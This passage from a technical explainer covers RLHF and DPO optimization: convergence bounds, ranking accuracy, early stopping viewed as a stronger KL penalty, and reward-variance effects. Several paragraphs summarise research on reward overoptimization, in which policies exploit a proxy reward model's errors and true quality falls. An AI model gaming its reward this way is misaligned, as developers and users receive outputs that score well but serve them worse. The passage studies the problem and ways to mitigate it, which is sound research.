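- RLHF, optimizing the policy by natural policy gradient: e^(−t)/β
- DPO, by gradient descent: (1 − β/n)^t/β

*Natural policy gradient* is a form of reinforcement learning that corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy.

With β = 0.1, n = 260,000 and t = 2,000, DPO's bound falls by less than 0.1% over the whole run and would take about 1.8 million steps to halve. These values of n and t are close to the dataset size and step count of Olmo 3's non-reasoning model. The bound for RLHF's policy stage falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ after 20 steps, ignoring constant factors. The reward model is the slow part of RLHF, with a bound that falls by only 0.8% over 2,000 steps.

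These figures are upper bounds on the error, so they do not show that DPO is slow. The actual error may be far smaller. The bound has to hold even for a parameter that affects only one pair out of 260,000. Averaging the loss over the dataset divides that pair's gradient by 260,000, so the parameter barely moves. A parameter that affects every pair in the same way moves 260,000 times as fast. Real preference datasets contain many patterns that recur across pairs, such as a preference for longer answers, and a model can learn these quickly.

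The theorems' setting also differs from practice in ways that affect the comparison. The theorems assume that every step uses the whole dataset, while an Olmo 3 step uses 128 pairs. The fast rate for RLHF requires an exact average over all possible responses, which PPO and GRPO can only estimate from samples.

Further training can't remove all the error, because the dataset is finite. Nika and colleagues put the remaining error at about √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy. Rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so an error bound above 1 is uninformative. With the numbers above and constants ignored, DPO's bound is below 1 only for policies with fewer than 26,000 parameters, so it is uninformative for a language model with billions.

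### Actual and idealized rankings

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared real models with the optimum directly. Their measure is *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. If a fraction α of raters prefer y_w, the optimum satisfies

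π\*(y_w|x)/π\*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues used the reference policy and the raters' votes to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimization would reach. They did this for a range of β values and took the median.

The four models tested, Zephyr, Tülu 2, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, compared with 93% to 99% at the optimum. Averaging log-probabilities per token, which removes the penalty on long responses, raised the models' accuracy to 53% or 54% and lowered accuracy at the optimum to between 73% and 98%. Across both measures, the gaps ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

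Early stopping explains at most part of these gaps. The test pairs came from the AlpacaFarm dataset, whereas Zephyr was trained on preferences from UltraFeedback. The idealized figure is for a policy optimized perfectly on the test pairs' own preferences, so the gap also includes any failure to generalize and any disagreement between the two sets of raters.

A second experiment avoids this problem by checking rankings on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. In the five-epoch Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell and margins grew steadily. But at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

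Yang and colleagues also showed that the loss on such a pair can fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the chosen one. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.47 when c is 5, 0.13 when c is 20, and 0.007 when c is 50. Some rankings are wrong even at the optimum. When 90% of raters agree, the optimum at this β shifts the log-probability gap by only 22 nats towards the chosen response, which is too little if c is 30.

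Liu and colleagues measured how ranking accuracy depends on β, using held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They also measured *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs with a positive margin, and the quality of responses on AlpacaEval 2. The results for Mistral 7B were:

| β | Ranking accuracy | Reward accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 50.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 71.8% | 14.0% |
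| 0.05 | 51.3% | 74.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 74.6% | 16.1% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 75.1% | 16.3% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 76.6% | 12.4% |

The optimum is a good guide to the main trend, since ranking accuracy rose as β fell. But the model with the highest ranking accuracy did not produce the best responses, and Tülu 2 7B broke down entirely at β = 0.005. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the win rate began to fall during a single run while ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving. A developer who selects checkpoints by response quality will therefore sometimes stop well before the loss reaches its minimum.

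Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, and their rankings may not hold for newer training methods such as length-normalized DPO.

### Stopped early or converged elsewhere

A policy can be far from the optimum because training ended while it was still approaching, or because training converged somewhere else. More steps would help only in the first case. The second can result from unrepresentative data, a restricted policy class or a different loss.

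A training curve can flatten before the model reaches the optimum. Olmo 3's learning rate fell linearly during DPO, and a policy moves less as the learning rate falls, whether or not it is near a minimum. In an earlier training stage of the retrained OLMo 2, the learning rate was exactly zero for the last 11 updates, so the model could not have changed however steep the loss was. The reward of the 24-billion-parameter Dicta-LM began to level off after 250 steps, but the RLHF objective also includes the KL penalty, which can keep changing while the reward stays flat. Two tests are more informative than these curves: computing the gradient over the whole dataset at the checkpoint, and raising the learning rate again to see whether the objective improves.

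That shows whether training has converged, but not whether it has converged to π\*. For RLHF, there is a test that doesn't require the normalizing sum Z(x). Rearranging the formula for the optimum shows that

r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

has the same value for every response to a prompt when π is the optimum. In the running example at β = 1, it is 0.47 for both responses at the optimum. After five DPO steps it is 0.72 for A and 0.27 for B. A developer can sample responses to a real prompt, score them with the reward model and see how much the values vary. If they vary widely and the gradient is still large, the run stopped early. If they vary widely and the gradient is close to zero, it converged elsewhere. The samples should include some from the reference, since the trained policy may no longer produce some of the responses on which it is furthest from the optimum.

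For DPO, the equivalent test compares each pair's margin with log(α/(1 − α))/β, which requires several raters per pair. With one label per pair, reward accuracy offers a rougher check. For any β, the policy in the tilted family has a positive margin wherever the preferred response has the higher reward. A run that had stopped partway along the family would therefore have small margins with the right signs. In Liu and colleagues' Mistral runs, 23% to 28% of held-out margins had the wrong sign. Some of those labels are probably mistaken, but a different β could not explain the rest. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.005 raised ranking accuracy by 21 points and reward accuracy by only 5, so it mostly enlarged margins rather than changing their signs.

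With only one label per comparison, whether training "stopped early" also depends on which optimum is meant. The training loss keeps falling as margins grow without limit, while the optimum for the wider population of raters has finite margins wherever people disagree. The validation loss estimates how well the policy predicts that population's preferences. Once it starts to rise, further training moves the policy closer to the training optimum but makes it worse at predicting what people prefer.

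## When stopping early acts like a stronger KL penalty

In some settings, a run that stops early ends exactly at the optimum for a larger β. The formula for the optimum then still describes the checkpoint, as long as we use that larger β. The idea comes from least squares regression, where the match is approximate. For policies the match can be exact, but only under conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

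### Early stopping and ridge regression

Least squares regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, using the weights that minimize the squared error on the data. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps them near zero. Starting gradient descent at zero and stopping early also keeps the weights small, without a penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace this method to applied mathematics in the 1970s and neural networks in the 1980s.

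We can compare the two methods one direction at a time. A direction is a combination of features, and its strength s measures how much the data vary along it. *Gradient flow* is the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero. After time t, it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the full least squares solution in a direction of strength s. Ridge regression with penalty λ fits a fraction s/(s + λ), which equals ts/(1 + ts) when λ = 1/t.

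| ts | Gradient flow, stopped at time t | Ridge regression, λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

Ridge regression and gradient flow stopped early both fit strong directions almost fully and weak ones hardly at all. Stopping at time t therefore acts much like a ridge penalty of λ = 1/t, and training for longer acts like lowering the penalty. But no single λ matches gradient flow exactly in every direction. To match it at t = 1, ridge regression would need a λ of 0.95 for a direction of strength 0.1, 0.58 for strength 1 and 0.0005 for strength 10.

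Ali and colleagues prove that the two methods are nevertheless similarly accurate. They define *risk* as the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights, and show that at every t, the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The risk has two parts, error from fitting the signal incompletely and error from fitting noise. Gradient flow fits every direction at least as fully as ridge regression does, so its error from incomplete fitting is never larger. The fraction it fits in each direction is at most 1.2985 times the fraction ridge regression fits. The error from noise is proportional to the square of this fraction, so it is at most 1.69 times as large.

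The theorem assumes that the data follow a linear model, with uncorrelated noise of equal variance, and that training starts at zero. It assumes nothing about the features, which may outnumber the observations. For predictions on new data, the proof covers only the risk averaged over true weights drawn with no preferred direction. When the risk is averaged in the same way and both methods are tuned optimally, the risk of gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the two best risks differed by 0.4%.

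These results limit how much worse early stopping can be than ridge regression, but it can also be much better. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that ridge regression can have a far higher risk than gradient descent on particular problems, even with the best λ. The last row of the table suggests one reason. Ridge regression leaves 9% of a strong direction unfitted, while gradient flow leaves less than 0.01%. If most of the signal lies in strong directions, ridge regression needs a much smaller λ, which makes it fit more noise in the weak ones. The paper also studies online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, as a single epoch of preference training does. Neither online nor ordinary gradient descent is better on every problem, so results for one don't automatically carry over to the other.

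*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends the comparison to steps of finite size. Under any learning-rate schedule, a stopped run exactly solves a generalized ridge problem, in which each direction can have its own penalty. Conversely, gradient descent can reach any ordinary ridge solution if it can use a separate learning rate for each direction.

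The claim that a checkpoint is optimal for *some* penalized objective is fairly weak. For policies it is almost trivial, because any policy that gives every response some probability is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward β · log(π/π_ref). The useful claim is that the checkpoint is optimal for the original reward at a different β.

Similar connections exist beyond squared error. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (Qian and Qian, 2019) cites a 2018 result for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, and extends the connection to convex losses in general. But a neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters. Early stopping also has other effects under a logistic loss like DPO's, which may have no finite minimizer.

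### An exact version for policies

*Mirror descent* generalizes gradient descent by allowing other measures of how far a step moves. If we measure steps by KL divergence, each step chooses the policy that maximizes

E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t)

where π_t is the current policy and η is the step size. This is the RLHF objective with π_t in place of the reference and 1/η in place of β, so we already know its solution:

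π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · exp(η · r)

Each step multiplies in the same factor. Starting from the reference, t steps give

π_t ∝ π_ref · exp(ηt · r)

Stopping after t steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/(ηt), even though the procedure doesn't penalize distance from the reference. In the running example with η = 1, each step multiplies the odds of A by 4. The policy produces A 50%, 80% and 94% of the time after one, two and three steps, which are the optima for β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

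Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, judge practical algorithms against this path. They measure the reference's *response coverage* by C, the average over prompts of one divided by the reference's probability of giving a best response, so a lower C is better. After t exact steps, the average reward is within (log C)/(ηt) of the maximum. In the running example, C is 5, so the bound after two steps is 0.80. The actual shortfall is 0.28.

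Now suppose the objective also includes the usual penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref). At the current policy, the penalty lowers the effective reward of each response by β · log(π_t/π_ref), apart from a constant. The mirror-descent step becomes

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(η · r)

The penalty moves the policy part of the way back towards the reference, and the reward then moves it towards higher-reward responses. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mixture of current policy and reference in Nash-MD, an algorithm that learns from preferences without a reward model.

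To find the effective β, write log(π_t/π_ref) as c_t · r plus a constant for each prompt. The step then gives

c_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ) · c_t + η

Since c₀ = 0, this is a geometric series with the sum c_t = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)/β. The effective β is 1/c_t:

β_eff = β/(1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)

The formula applies when ηβ is greater than 0 and at most 1. With η = 1, it gives:

| Steps | Effective β without a penalty | Effective β with a penalty of β = 0.1 |
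|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.244 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.101 |

The penalty has little effect at first, but it eventually stops the effective β from falling below 0.1. Without it, the effective β keeps falling towards zero. In both cases, every checkpoint belongs to the tilted family. After five steps, the penalized policy is indistinguishable from that of a fully converged run at β = 0.244.

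The match is exact for policies because the log-ratios of all responses keep the same proportions throughout training. With a penalty, they all approach their final values at the same rate, which depends only on η and β. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) studies gradient descent on a ridge objective, where a direction of strength s approaches its final value at a rate that depends on s + λ. Strong directions therefore converge faster than weak ones, and the proportions change during training.

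The result also depends on measuring steps by KL divergence. If we used squared Euclidean distance between probabilities instead, a step would add to the probability of a good response rather than multiply it, and the path would generally leave the tilted family. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2020), in *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent*, analyse the statistical performance of mirror descent stopped early.

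### The KL penalty in reward-model experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported an early sign that language models behave similarly. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its scores the *gold reward*. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimized policies against these *proxies* with PPO. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell, because the policy was increasingly exploiting the proxy's errors.

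Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not change the curve of gold reward against KL. Stopping a run without a penalty at the same KL would have given the same gold reward, so they described the penalty's effect as similar to early stopping.

At a given KL, however, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one. A tilted policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, so no other policy with the same KL can have a higher proxy reward. The checkpoints from runs without a penalty therefore cannot have belonged to the tilted family. Stopping early and adding a penalty gave different policies that happened to score equally well on the gold reward.

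Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without an explicit penalty still had some regularization, because PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, much as the 1/η term does in mirror descent. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one, and they did not know why.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also finds that KL predicts the gold reward well, at least for methods that select among the reference's responses. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The improvement in gold reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL from the reference. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for tilted policies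 and for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

If the formula is right, the useful amount of KL grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. The formula helps a developer decide how far to move along the tilted family, but it doesn't show whether a training run stays in that family. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so the amount of KL alone does not predict the gold reward across methods.

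### A test with reference resets

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a more direct test of the formula for effective β. They studied *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current policy. If every round of training converges, k rounds at β lead to

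π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k · r/β)

This is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. It is also exact mirror descent with a step size of 1/β.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model supplying the gold reward. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, and another used β = 0.06 without resets. The formula predicts similar optima after 1,200 steps. At that point the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

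Weakening the penalty did not reproduce this advantage. On a plot of gold reward against KL from the initial model, resets did better than every fixed β Ackermann and colleagues tried. They also tested a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, giving each round the same ideal optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

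Across four models, the gold reward model preferred the trained policy's summary to a reference summary at these rates:

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

If both methods had reached their shared optimum, they would have produced the same policy, with the same gold reward. Their gold rewards differed despite similar proxy rewards, so at least one method did not end at that optimum. Gao and colleagues found the reverse, with similar gold rewards despite different proxy rewards. Agreement on one measure is therefore not good evidence that two policies are the same.

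Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets to what happens late in each round, when the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its parameters barely affect the proxy reward. They found that the proxy was also more accurate there. The advantage was much less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Resets had a win rate of 17.4%, versus 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The rates were 27.1% versus 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and 49.2% versus 52.8% at 3 billion. So the optimum of the proxy objective can be a poor guide to true quality on one task and an adequate one on another.

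### What the correspondence requires

The exact result for policies assumes exact updates in policy space, a fixed reward and no shared parameters. Training a neural network undermines all three assumptions.

Developers can't make the exact update, which multiplies the probability of every possible response by exp(η · r). Instead, they change the network's parameters using a sample of responses. Ordinary policy-gradient steps can leave the tilted family even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response.

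Generating text one token at a time is not an obstacle in principle. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) explains that the token-level penalties add up to the KL divergence over complete responses when later tokens count as much as earlier ones. But updating the next token's probabilities exactly would require averaging exp(η · r) over every possible continuation.

Some algorithms target the mirror-descent step directly by fitting log(π_{t+1}/π_t) to the rewards with a squared error. The exact target is η · r − log Z, where Z is a normalizing sum that, unlike the one in DPO's derivation, doesn't cancel. One common shortcut replaces log Z with η times the mean reward, which is smaller. In the running example, with η = 1 and B's reward set to zero, log Z is 0.47 and the mean reward is 0.28. The targets then imply probabilities that sum to 1.21, which no policy can satisfy. The best fit produces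 A 45% of the time, compared with 50% after the exact step. With more than two responses, the best fit holds back high-reward responses the most, so the policy is no longer in the tilted family. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses this kind of approximation as a form of regularization in its own right.

Sampling causes another error. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers training on a fixed set of responses from the reference, weighted by exp(r/β). If the responses in the set account for only half of the optimum's probability, a policy restricted to that set falls short of the optimum on the RLHF objective by at least β · log 2. More epochs on the same responses can't close this gap. Repeating the procedure with new responses from the updated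 policy gives mirror descent, but each imperfect step adds some drift.

Huang and colleagues calculate how much error is tolerable. Over T steps, their theorem preserves nearly the same bound on reward as exact mirror descent if the KL divergence of each new policy from its exact target is at most

1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT))

With the running example's C of 5 and ten steps, the limit is about 0.00001 nats per step. Staying within this limit is a sufficient condition, so a less accurate run may still do well. The theorem also concerns reward and coverage, and a policy can do well on both without belonging to the tilted family.

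The equivalence between stopping early and a stronger KL penalty assumes a fixed reward. If developers replace the reward model halfway through a run, exact mirror descent tilts the reference by the average of the old and new rewards. The checkpoint is optimal for that average, but generally not for either reward model at any β. Nash-MD replaces the reward with the probability of beating a mixture of the current policy and the reference, which changes at every step.

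GRPO often divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which also changes the scale of the reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is about 0.5 on a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time and 0.1 on one that it answers correctly 1% of the time. The same difference in reward therefore counts five times as much on the harder prompt. Even if the updates were otherwise exact, each prompt would have its own effective β, so no single β would describe the model.

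A table with a separate entry for every prompt and response has no shared parameters. It could follow the exact path, but training would have no effect on prompts outside the dataset. Language models generalize because their parameters are shared, so an update for one prompt can also change the responses to another.

Stopping early can still act like a stronger KL penalty when prompts share parameters. Huang and colleagues analyse policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, up to a normalizing constant, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. An exact mirror-descent step then adds η times the reward's weights to the policy's weights, so every checkpoint stays in the tilted family even though all prompts share the parameters. More generally, the correspondence depends on whether the network can represent the tilted policies and whether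 its updates reach them. This is more plausible for a short run that only slightly changes a large model than for a long one, because a network's features also change as it trains.

The earlier test for convergence to π\*, which compares rewards with log(π/π_ref) on sampled responses, can also check whether a checkpoint is in the tilted family when β_eff is unknown. If it is, plotting log(π/π_ref) against the reward gives a straight line for each prompt, and all the lines have the same slope, 1/β_eff. If that shared slope is shallower than 1/β, the run stopped early in the sense of the formula, and the optimum at β_eff describes the model exactly. If the lines are straight but have different slopes, each prompt needs its own β. If the points scatter widely around any line, changing β won't make the optimum match the checkpoint.

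## Different routes to the same optimum

A run stopped early can end outside the tilted family in many ways, and the training method affects where it ends. An example with three responses shows this. The reference policy produces a, b and c 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Each response has its own trainable parameter, a *logit*, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. The data include every pair, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same optimum, which produces a 40.0% of the time, b 38.9% and c 21.1%.

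### Four first steps

All four methods below start at the reference, where the KL penalty has zero slope. The first step therefore depends only on the rewards and on how the method uses them.

Mirror descent's path stays in the tilted family. It adds a multiple of the reward to each logit, so it moves the logits in the direction (0, 1, 2).

Policy gradient follows the slope of the expected reward. For the logit of response y, that slope is π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward, here 0.35. For responses a, b and c, the direction is (−0.245, 0.163, 0.083). Although c has the highest reward, b's logit increases more because the policy produces b five times as often as c.

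DPO pushes the two logits in a pair apart in proportion to the gap between how often raters prefer one response and the rate implied by the policy's margin. At the start, the implied rate is 50% for every pair. Raters prefer b to a, and c to b, 73.1% of the time, so the gap for each of those pairs is 23.1 percentage points. They prefer c to a 88.1% of the time, so the gap for that pair is 38.1 points.

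If developers draw the three pairs equally often, c gains 0.231 + 0.381 = 0.612 and a loses the same amount. Wins over a push b up as much as losses to c push it down, so the direction is (−0.612, 0, 0.612). If developers instead draw both responses from the reference, 35% of the pairs compare a with b, 7% compare a with c, and 2.5% compare b with c. The remaining draws produce the same response twice and don't affect the direction. Weighting the gaps by these frequencies gives (−0.108, 0.075, 0.032).

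The length of each step depends on the learning rate, so a fair comparison scales the steps to the same small KL divergence from the reference. For small steps, this divergence is half the variance of the logit changes over the reference's responses. The table gives the rises per unit of √(2 · KL):

| Method | Rise in log-probability of b | Rise in log-probability of c | Rise in expected reward |
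|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1.14 | 2.88 | 0.572 |
| Policy gradient | 1.59 | 1.15 | 0.514 |
| DPO, uniform pairs | 1.14 | 2.88 | 0.572 |
| DPO, reference pairs | 1.61 | 1.08 | 0.510 |

At a KL of 0.005, for instance, mirror descent and uniform DPO raise c from 5% to 6.6%, while the other two methods raise it to only 5.5% or 5.6% and give b more of the probability they take from a. The methods differ much less in expected reward, so someone who tracked only reward and KL could easily overlook the difference in where the probability goes.

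### How often each response counts

Policy gradient and reference-pair DPO both multiply the push on a response by how often the reference produces it, so they give little push to c, which the reference rarely produces. Mirror descent and uniform DPO don't use this weighting, so the results don't divide into reinforcement learning and DPO.

When the gap t between two rewards is small, σ(t) − ½ is approximately t/4. Uniform DPO then changes each response's logit in proportion to its reward minus the unweighted average reward. Subtracting that average shifts every logit equally, which leaves the policy unchanged, so this is a mirror-descent step. Reference-pair DPO follows the policy gradient, changing each logit in proportion to π_ref(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward under π_ref.

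In the example, mirror descent and uniform DPO match exactly only because the rewards, though not close together, are equally spaced. The pushes on b from its comparisons with a and c therefore cancel at every step, which keeps the whole uniform-DPO run in the tilted family. If c had a reward of 3, mirror descent would raise c's logit relative to a's by 3 times as much as b's, and uniform DPO's first step would raise it by 2.8 times as much. With a reward of 10, the factors would be 10 and 3.7. A preference rate can't exceed 100%, so a huge reward gap changes DPO's first step hardly more than a large one does.

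Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the role of frequency in DPO more generally. In one step, a response moves in proportion to its frequency in the data times the gap between its actual win rate and the win rate that the policy implies. They conclude that a response's probability stays the same if the two win rates are equal. With one logit per response, the logit stays the same, but the probability can still change. In the uniform-DPO step, b's logit doesn't change, but its probability rises from 25% to 27.7% because a loses more probability than c gains.

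The choice of pairs also affects how quickly DPO converges. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study policies with one logit per response and rewards between 0 and 1. With uniform pairs and a suitable learning rate, every error in the policy's implied reward gaps is at most 0.588^T after T steps, or less than 0.005 after ten. They also mix uniform pairs with pairs that contrast a response the policy has learned to favour with one it has learned to avoid. With this mixture, DPO converges quadratically, so each step roughly squares the error once it is small.

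Those rates assume exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the mixed sampler's error shrinks only at a linear rate until it reaches the noise level. A practical version still beat ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on a dataset of safety preferences.

Sampling matters in a similar way for methods that don't use pairs. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses policies that learn from their own responses, weighted by reward. In the one-logit setting, training always reaches the best policy, but it proceeds on two time scales. Under certain conditions, training is faster with data from a source other than the current policy.

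### Checkpoints along the way

The differences persist after the first step. With a learning rate of 1, policy gradient takes five steps to double c's probability to 10%. Reference-pair DPO gets slightly past 10% in four steps with a learning rate of 5. The table compares these checkpoints with the point at which c reaches 10% in the tilted family, where uniform DPO's path lies:

| Policy | a | b | c |
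|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Tilted family, when c reaches 10% | 57.9% | 32.1% | 10.0% |
| Policy gradient, after 5 steps | 46.5% | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| DPO on reference pairs, after 4 steps | 44.8% | 44.8% | 10.3% |
| Shared optimum | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% |

Policy gradient and reference-pair DPO both raise b's share above its final 38.9%, then lower it as c catches up. A run that stops at the peak produces b more often than the reference, the optimum or any policy between them in the tilted family.

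The policy-gradient checkpoint fails the straight-line test for the tilted family, because log(π/π_ref) rises by 0.96 from a to b but by only 0.14 from b to c. The first slope suggests an effective β of 1.04, which would mean that training has almost finished, while the second suggests 7.1, which would mean that it has barely begun. The checkpoint's expected reward is 0.635, at a KL of 0.120 from the reference. A tilted policy could reach the same expected reward at a KL of 0.104.

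Weighting by probability also matters when several responses are equally good. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 10%. Mirror descent multiplies both by the same factor, which preserves the 3:1 ratio. Policy gradient raises the more likely answer's logit three times as fast, so the ratio grows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how, without a KL penalty, this leads the policy to collapse onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

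The path of policy gradient even depends on how finely we divide the bad responses. If we replace a with 100 responses that each have a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.7%, the optimum still produces b and c as often as before, and so does a mirror-descent step. Under policy gradient, however, each of the 100 logits hardly moves because each response is rare, so less probability shifts to c. In the units of the first table, c's gain falls from 1.15 to 0.55, while b's rises slightly to 1.67. Language models have vast numbers of individually rare bad responses, so this version of the example is closer to practice.

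### Reward variance and the speed of training

The slope of the expected reward also determines how fast a policy-gradient run improves. In the one-logit model without a penalty, the expected reward initially rises at a rate of

Σ_y π(y)² · (r(y) − r̄)²

The rate can't exceed the *reward variance*, which is the average squared distance of the reward from its mean over the policy's own responses. In the example, the rate is 0.093 and the variance is 0.33. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce, the variance is small and training is slow, however good the optimum is.

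Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for language models that generate text token by token. Under gradient flow on the RLHF objective, the time it takes the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. This applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. The dependence on V is fairly weak, since V has to fall by a factor of 1,000 to make the bound ten times as large. The bound also contains constants that depend on the network, the response length and the KL weight.

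Developers usually judge reward models by *accuracy*, the share of pairs that they rank correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no variance over likely responses. Razin and colleagues show that, when the policy has one logit per response, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward take arbitrarily long to improve. If the starting policy produces some good response reasonably often, there is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model that improves the true reward quickly, so after any finite amount of training, the perfectly accurate model can lead to a worse policy.

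The three-response example shows a milder form of this. Suppose a faulty reward model swaps the top two rewards, giving b a 2 and c a 1. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but the variance of its rewards is 0.75 instead of 0.33 because the policy produces b much more often than c. After five steps of policy gradient, the true expected reward is 0.77 with the faulty model and 0.63 with the correct one. At their respective optima, the order reverses, with 0.79 for the faulty model and 0.81 for the correct one, so someone who compared only the optima would choose the worse reward model for a five-step run.

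To test this on language models, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained Pythia 2.8B for six epochs with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. They built five reward models that differed in how many training prompts came with responses from the starting policy. They also made a perfectly accurate one by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. All the reward models had the same overall scale.

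| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

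Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on dataset responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

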